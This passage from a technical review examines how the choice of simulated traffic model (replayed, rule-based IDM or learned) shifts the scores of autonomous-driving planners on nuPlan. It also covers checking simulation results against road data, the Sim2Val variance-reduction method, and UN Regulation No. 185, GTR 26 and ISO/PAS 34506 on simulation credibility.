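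According to Hagedorn and colleagues, rule-based planners get worse gradually, for example by not changing lanes, while learned planners fail suddenly. CaRL was trained among IDM cars, which may be why it did so badly once the gaps between cars closed. One exception is Diffusion Planner, whose score rose from 16 to 27 in dense traffic. Each density has only ten scenes, so one extra failure can lower a planner's score by up to 10 points, and differences of that size mean little.

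### Why the two studies disagree

nuPlan-R and SMART traffic both come from neural networks, yet PlanTF gains 13 points on the hard scenes in one and loses a point or two in the other. Scores from replayed traffic help to explain this. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, list them for most of the planners, and *PlanAgent* (2024) lists one for the IDM planner. The table combines them with the results above for the hard scenes:

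| Planner | Replay | nuPlan-R | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 67 | 75 | 74 |
| IDM planner | 56 | 57 | 62 | 55 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 76 | 69 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 70 | 73 | 60 | 58 |

The nuPlan-R scores are close to the replay scores. PlanTF also beats PDM-Closed in replay, so the reversal does not require a learned traffic model. The match is closer on the random scenes, where nuPlan-R's results for the five highest-scoring planners are within one point of the replay results reported by Distelzweig and colleagues and in *MDG* (2025).

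This is probably because nuPlan-R leaves many vehicles on their recorded paths. The diffusion model also receives a goal for each car it controls, and if those goals come from the recording, they steer the car back towards its recorded path. An imitation planner that stays near the human's path then meets much the same traffic as the human did, so that path remains safe. SMART controls all the simulated cars, so the whole scene can develop differently from the recording. The recorded human path scores 86 on hard scenes in nuPlan-R but only 64 in SMART traffic.

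One of Hagedorn and colleagues' figures fits this explanation poorly. Over eight seconds, their SMART cars were on average 0.75 m from the recorded positions, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. The human's path should then be much safer among SMART cars, but it scored lower there. Parked and queuing cars may lower the average distance, and the planner tests last almost twice as long. Running nuPlan-R with every vehicle reacting, or SMART with only the nearest few reacting, would show how much the share of replayed vehicles matters.

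Another experiment found a smaller drop for the human path. *WorldOcc* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a scene as a grid of small three-dimensional cells and scores planners between 0 and 1. The human path scored 0.864 in recorded traffic, 0.804 when a network trained by imitation moved some of the vehicles, and 0.753 when those vehicles tried to cause a collision.

Most of the planners in that experiment scored nearly the same in recorded and imitation-trained traffic. This is weak evidence that the choice of traffic model doesn't matter, because the planners completed only 7 to 33% of their routes and may have failed before they met many other vehicles. Among hostile vehicles, the score of Ego-MLP, a planner that receives no information about its surroundings, fell from 0.241 to 0.065. But the score of a planner that always drives straight, and so also cannot react to other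 vehicles, fell only from 0.224 to 0.221.

### SPACeR's test with 38 planners

Chang and colleagues asked whether the road users in SPACeR, their anchored self-play model, are good for evaluating planners. They scored 38 planners in three kinds of traffic: log replay, the imitation model CAT-K and SPACeR. Eighteen of the planners were trained through self-play. Ten sample many smooth curves along the lane and choose the best-scoring one, and ten follow the IDM with settings from defensive to aggressive.

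The researchers then correlated the planners' scores in replay with their scores in SPACeR and CAT-K traffic. The correlation was lower for SPACeR on every measure. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's traffic reacts more and penalises unsafe planners more realistically.

Low agreement with replay is poor evidence of realism, because cars moving at random would produce even lower agreement. Peng, Luo and colleagues interpreted the same kind of comparison the opposite way, treating replay results as the truth. Neither interpretation is reliable, because replay is right in only some scenes.

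The study's examples have the same problem. In two scenes, the planner crashed when CAT-K controlled the other cars, but when SPACeR controlled them, one slowed down and the crash did not happen. SPACeR removed a false alarm if a human driver would also have slowed down, but otherwise it created a false pass.

The set of planners allows a partial check of the traffic models without road data. Chang and colleagues include a curve-sampling planner with its collision check switched off, and they trained some of the self-play policies with a reward for colliding. Such planners should rank near the bottom if the test traffic is sound. A table of their ranks under each kind of traffic would be more convincing than the correlations.

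### Too aggressive, too accommodating?

Montali and colleagues describe replayed cars as too aggressive and rule-following cars as too accommodating. If so, a planner should score lowest in replay, highest among IDM cars and somewhere in between in good learned traffic. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed fits this pattern, scoring 65 in replay, 67 in nuPlan-R, 74 with SMART and 75 with the IDM. But the two imitation planners score higher in replay than among IDM cars, on both standard and hard scenes.

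This is partly because nuPlan does not count many of the rear-end crashes with replayed cars against the planner, and because imitation planners tend to stay close to the human driver's path. IDM cars adjust their speed only for a vehicle directly ahead.

SMART's results support half of the account, since nearly every planner did worse with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic. But on the standard scenes, nearly every planner also scored lower with SMART traffic than with replay, so SMART's difficulty does not fall between that of IDM and replay. The lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, because a SMART car that drives badly due to its own accumulated errors also lowers the planner's score.

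Replay and IDM traffic therefore distort results by different amounts depending on the planner and the manoeuvre, so an engineer cannot correct for the distortion by adding a fixed number of points to every replay score or subtracting a fixed number from every IDM score.

Some researchers avoid reactive traffic in tests for this reason. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive cars to train a driving model but replays recorded traffic when testing it. The paper argues that with reactive traffic, the test result would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the quality of the vehicle's driving. Replay makes tests easy to repeat, but the result still depends on both, because replay is also a traffic model with its own errors.

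### Does learned traffic favour planners trained on the same data?

A planner trained on nuPlan's recordings predicts that other cars will behave as they do in those recordings. If the traffic model was trained on the same recordings, including their labelling errors and local driving habits, its cars will tend to behave as the planner predicts. The planner could then do well because it was trained on the same data as the traffic model, and lose that advantage in another city.

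Distelzweig and colleagues found that the traffic model determined which of two planners scored higher. Both planners choose among the same kind of candidate paths. SPDM assumes that other cars will keep their current speed and direction, while BIBeR predicts their movements with a network trained on 150,000 nuPlan scenes and accounts for how they might respond to its plan. In the 30 crowded lane changes, SPDM scored higher among IDM cars (84.1 to 81.2), but BIBeR scored higher among SMART cars (70.0 to 63.4).

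The researchers attribute the reversal to SMART driving more like a human, which makes BIBeR's predictions useful. But SMART and BIBeR both learned from nuPlan, and shared data would produce the same reversal. BIBeR's advantage also doesn't extend to ordinary driving, since SPDM scored slightly higher on the standard scenes even in SMART traffic, 88.5 to 87.4.

Other results count against a strong version of the objection. The imitation planners in Hagedorn and colleagues' study had learned from nuPlan, as SMART had, but their scores on standard scenes fell more than those of the rule-based planners. Most imitation planners scored higher in nuPlan-R, but the large share of replayed traffic there is a simpler explanation for their gains.

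IDM traffic is not neutral either, because PDM-Closed uses the IDM to choose speeds for its candidate paths and CaRL was trained among IDM cars. A traffic model trained on another company's recordings from other cities would allow a fairer comparison. Hagedorn and colleagues trained versions of SMART on varying amounts of nuPlan and Waymo data, but tested the planners only against one trained on nuPlan. Repeating the tests with a version trained only on Waymo data would show whether the imitation planners' results depend on sharing training data with the traffic model.

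Such a test could expose a bias, but it could not show which ranking is correct. None of these studies compares its ranking with results from real roads, so none shows whether PDM-Closed or PlanTF would drive better there.

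## Checking simulated results against the road, and what regulators require

Only road data can show which traffic model gives the right test results. Engineers can re-run a single real drive in simulation, compare how often events occur in simulation and on the road over many drives, or check whether several versions of the software rank in the same order in both.

### Re-running a real drive

In re-simulation, the same software version that drove a recorded scene on the road drives it again in the simulator. Engineers then compare the two runs by where the vehicle ended up, how hard it braked and how close it came to other road users. If the real vehicle stopped 2 m short of a crossing but the simulated one rolls onto it, the simulator has a fault, perhaps in its brake model, camera images or calculation timing.

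If the other road users follow the recording, this check cannot reveal a fault in a traffic model, because no traffic model is running. Engineers have to let the model move the other road users and then compare their movements with the recorded ones. A single drive is weak evidence, because a model that gives the driver behind a 30% chance of making room may be right even if the real driver did not. Engineers can instead collect 200 encounters for which the model gave a chance of about 30%. If the model is right, about 60 of the real drivers should have made room, give or take 6 or 7. If 90 did, the simulated drivers make room too rarely.

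Even 200 encounters only show how people reacted to what the automated vehicle did on those drives. If its software always waited for a large gap, there is no data on how people would react when it takes a small one.

### Comparing rates over many drives

If an automated vehicle brakes hard once every 500 km on the road, engineers will have about 100 events after 50,000 km. They will then know the rate with a typical error of 10%, which is enough to detect a simulator that produces twice as many. Crashes are too rare to check this way, since at the American average of 1.9 crashes per million miles, 100 crashes would take more than 50 million miles (80 million km).

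Developers can compare near misses instead, if near misses are a good guide to crashes. The European Commission examined this using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that when one crash was paired with one stretch of normal driving, the distance indicated greater danger for the crash in 88% of pairs. Time to collision scored 0.832. However, a measure that distinguishes crashes from normal driving does not necessarily predict how many crashes a given number of near misses will lead to. For example, simulated drivers who react faster than people could have the right number of near misses but too few crashes.

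A correct total can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a vehicle brakes hard eight times per 1,000 km, four times at junctions and four on motorways, while the simulator produces six at junctions and two on motorways. The totals agree, but a developer planning a city service without motorways would overestimate the rate of hard braking by 50%.

### Comparing versions of the software

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know whether the new version drives better than the old one. Checking a simulated ranking on the road takes a lot of driving if the versions perform similarly. If the old version brakes hard 2.0 times per 1,000 km and the new one 1.8 times, each has to drive about 380,000 km before the difference is twice its standard error. With only three versions, the simulated and road rankings would agree by chance one time in six.

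Developers also rarely put a version on the road after it has failed in simulation, so their road data comes mostly from versions that passed. They can use it to discover false passes but not false alarms. Checking the nuPlan results against the road would require testing every planner whose rank changed with the traffic model, including those with poor scores.

### Reactions that nobody observes

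Vehicle physics is easier to validate than traffic behaviour because engineers can repeat the experiment. On a test track they can brake from 15 m/s ten times with the same pedal pressure, measure the stopping distances, and repeat the test on a wet surface. They can't send a driver back to the same moment and move the automated vehicle to a different lane, so they can't observe how that driver would have reacted.

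A developer could still measure average reactions by having the vehicle choose at random between two harmless merging gaps, say 25 m and 35 m, and comparing how the drivers behind respond. The random choice avoids the bias of recorded cut-ins, many of which happen because the driver behind has slowed down. A cut-in at 3 m would be unsafe to test this way, so evidence on reactions to the most dangerous cut-ins has to come from crash records or from volunteers in driving simulators.

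Traffic behaviour also differs between cities and changes over time. For example, drivers may treat automated vehicles differently once they are used to them. A brake model remains valid until someone changes the brakes or tyres, but a driver model may not be valid in another city or at a later date.

### Sim2Val

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to reduce the number of road tests needed to measure the software's average performance. The method is not meant to prove that the simulator is accurate. It requires paired results from testing the same software in the same event on the road and in simulation, and it also uses a larger number of events that were only simulated.

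The method is an old statistical technique called control variates. Let F be the road result for an event, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and G the simulated result for the same event. With n pairs and k extra simulated results G′, the estimate of the average road result is

estimate = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG′ over the k extra events

The number β sets how strongly the simulation corrects the road average. Suppose 100 road events have an average distance of 10 m, and the simulator gives an average of 12 m for the same events and 11 m for 10,000 extra events. Judging by the simulations, the 100 road events happened to have 1 m more room than usual. With β = 1, the estimate is therefore (10 − 12) + 11 = 9 m.

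The simulator in this example overestimates the distance by 2 m, but the error cancels out because the method uses only the difference between two simulated averages, and both contain it. A biased simulator can therefore still help, as long as its values tend to rise and fall with those measured on the road.

### How much road driving it saves

Luo and colleagues show that the best choice of β is

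β = k/(k + n) × Cov(G, F) / Var(G)

and that the variance of the estimate is then

Var(estimate) = (1/n) × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²] × Var(F)

Here ρ is the correlation between road and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n, so the bracket gives the share that remains. If ρ² is 0.5 and n is 100, then 100 extra simulations leave 75% of the variance, 900 leave 55% and 9,900 leave 50.5%. More simulations bring the variance closer to half but never below it, because the rest comes from differences between road events that the simulator does not reproduce. Halving the variance has the same effect as doubling the number of road events, and makes the confidence interval 29% narrower.

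A simulator whose results are unrelated to those on the road does little damage, because β then falls to nearly zero. Luo and colleagues found this with a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07. Adding 400 simulated runs to 200 real ones reduced the variance by less than 1%.

Luo and colleagues also ran the method entirely inside nuPlan, with a planner that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Simulations with reactive road users stood in for road tests, and simulations that needed less computation, in which the other road users followed fixed paths, served as the simulator. At junctions, the two kinds of simulation agreed poorly on whether time to collision fell below one second, with a correlation of about 0.43. By the formula, a correlation this low can reduce the variance by at most 18%. They raised the correlation by training a small neural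 network to predict the reactive result from features of the scene and several measurements that take little computation.

### NVIDIA's road and simulator results

Developers seldom publish comparisons between their simulators and their road tests. Luo and colleagues provide one from NVIDIA, where most of them work. The driving system they studied is end-to-end, meaning that one trained model handles the whole driving task. They rebuilt events from its road tests in a simulator that can render new camera views. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the software drive in closed loop for eight seconds. They compared the simulated and road results on the distance to the nearest other road user ten seconds into the event and on the average distance from the centre of the lane.

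The table gives three of their results, with typical errors calculated from the published variances. The distances are presumably in metres.

| Measurement | Road events | Extra simulated events | Road data only | Road data and simulation | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest road user, junctions | 138 | 781 | 10.6 ± 1.0 | 9.6 ± 0.4 | 82.9% |
| Nearest road user, bends | 75 | 423 | 10.8 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 0.7 | 69.5% |
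| Distance from lane centre, junctions | 138 | 781 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 81.7% |

For the first measurement, reaching the same precision with road data alone would have taken 807 events. The correlation was 0.995. With this number of simulations, even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%.

These correlations are not strong evidence that the simulated traffic was realistic. Luo and colleagues do not explain how the other road users moved after the first two seconds. The same software drove the vehicle on the road and in simulation, so the simulated vehicle probably stayed close to its recorded path, and even replayed traffic is accurate near that path.

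The correlation also depends on how much the events differ. The published variance implies that the distance to the nearest road user varied between junction events with a standard deviation of about 12 m. A simulator that starts from the recorded scene will reproduce most of the difference between an empty junction and a crowded one, however its drivers react. Even with a correlation of 0.995, the typical remaining error in a single event is about 1.2 m. An error of that size hardly affects the average, but it could change the verdict in the cut-in at 3 m.

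### Where the method stops working

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method estimates averages and may miss rare, dangerous outcomes. If none of the 138 road events ends in a crash, for example, F is always zero, so the covariance and β are zero too. The estimated crash rate is then zero, even if the vehicle crashes in a tenth of the simulations.

The paired events and the extra simulated events also have to come from the same kind of driving. Suppose the engineers in the example above choose 10,000 busy events as the extra ones, and the average simulated distance is 8 m instead of 11 m. The estimate drops from 9 m to 6 m, although the software's driving has not changed. Luo and colleagues also mention this problem, which arises because developers tend to collect interesting events.

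The method also needs road results from the version it evaluates, so it can shorten a road-testing programme but cannot show whether a new version is safe enough to begin one. For that decision, engineers have to assume that the simulator's errors on the old version carry over to the new one. A new planner that merges more assertively would depend on reactions from other road users that the old pairs don't contain.

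### What the research literature checks

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce differences between simulation and reality. It divides a test into six components, including the other road users and their behaviour. In 76% of the studies, researchers try to reduce a difference, mostly in how realistic the scenarios and road users are or in what the sensors perceive.

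Nearly all the studies (94%) report some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 of the 235 report measurements from more than one of four groups: perception, the behaviour of the driving system, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even measurements from more than one group do not establish that a particular difference changes a test's verdict.

They also separate the real-world information that goes into a simulator from the evidence used to evaluate it. A learned traffic model contains a lot of real-world information, but comparing its trajectories with other recordings tests only how realistic the model is, not whether a verdict from a simulation test is valid.

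The same caution applies to tests that put a real car among virtual traffic, as Feng and colleagues did. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore do not assume that using more physical components makes a comparison stronger.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

Regulators have started to accept simulation as evidence. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) lists three UN regulations, including No. 157 on automated lane keeping, that allow virtual tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical ones. In physical tests on a track, the other vehicle is usually a dummy or has a trained driver who follows a set path. Comparing a simulation with these tests can validate the simulated brakes and sensors, but it shows very little about how ordinary drivers react.

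Two new sets of rules cover automated driving in general. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is its counterpart under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted both in June 2026, but No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that No. 185 will count as adopted under the 1958 agreement unless more than a fifth of its parties object within six months.

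According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for GTR 26 requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor their vehicles after release. They must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". A simulation is credible in this sense if it is trustworthy enough for its purpose.

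These criteria set no pass mark, such as a minimum realism score. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN forum that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its simulator is good enough, and the authority has to judge the argument. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft GTR.

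The most useful provision for traffic models may be one on scope. A June 2026 proposal to amend the draft GTR would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that together run a virtual test) and identify its limitations, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Under the draft of No. 185, assessors may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, but the European Commission expects these tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

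Suppose a manufacturer's simulated drivers follow the IDM and have no reaction delay. An accurate statement of limitations would mention the missing delay, and the cut-in at 3 m would then be outside the toolchain's scope because its result depends on reaction time. The cut-in at 12 m could stay in scope, provided the manufacturer had dealt with the IDM's excessive braking.

### ISO/PAS 34506

The new rules require credible simulators but do not specify how to assess them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one method, ISO/PAS 34506, in 2026. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. The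 method can support the evidence a manufacturer submits under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace that regulation's requirements.

The scheme assesses how well a simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it. For a learned traffic model, an assessor might examine how closely its reactions match those of real drivers, which recordings its developers used and how they removed labelling errors, and whether the planned tests resemble the situations in those recordings. A model could do well on the first two checks and still be unsuitable for a test full of near-crashes.

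Wayve, a British developer of automated driving software, contributed to the standard. Its policy lead, Daniel Quirke, welcomed it but hoped it would grow to "cover the latest advances in simulation methods". He did not name any, but learned road users and camera images generated by neural networks are likely candidates, since an assessor cannot check either by reading a list of equations.

Assessing each part separately may also not be enough. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for judging simulations, including the European Commission's rules, which it finds general and qualitative. All five were designed for single models, and extending them to several connected models raises unsolved problems. In the driving Turing test by Tang and colleagues, the simulator never passed the participants' indicator signals to the driver model, a fault that a separate check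 of the driver model would not have found.

### Do the rules favour models that people can inspect?

The GlobalAutoRegs summaries of the two UN regulations and the Highways News description of ISO/PAS 34506 mention no separate requirements for behaviour models and no preference for models that people can inspect. The full texts may still include such provisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who co-led the ISO project, called the UN rules "technology neutral" in a comment in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), but he was referring to automated driving, not simulated traffic.

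A duty to document limitations makes hand-specified models easier to defend, because an engineer can read the limits of a model such as the IDM from its equation. The developers of a network with seven million parameters have to look for its limits with tests, since they can't read them from the parameters, and they may miss some. But a fault still distorts the result even when it is known. If an authority accepted IDM traffic because the model's equation is simple, it could approve a vehicle whose reckless cut-ins passed only because the simulated drivers brake instantly. A learned model with measured reaction times would be better evidence for that test, even if nobody could explain how it produces them.

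In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end driving systems need their own requirements, because people have limited insight into the systems' decisions, may be unable to reproduce their behaviour and can struggle to find the cause of an accident. All three concerns could apply to learned traffic models, although developers can make a simulation reproducible by storing the random numbers it used.

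Regulators also have yet to agree on how much uncertainty a virtual test may have. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a UN workshop on allowing virtual tests in place of physical ones in other vehicle regulations left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved. For a traffic model, a safety margin would have to cover reactions that nobody has measured. One way to set the margin is to repeat each test with slower and less attentive simulated drivers, and to accept a pass only if the automated vehicle still avoids a collision.
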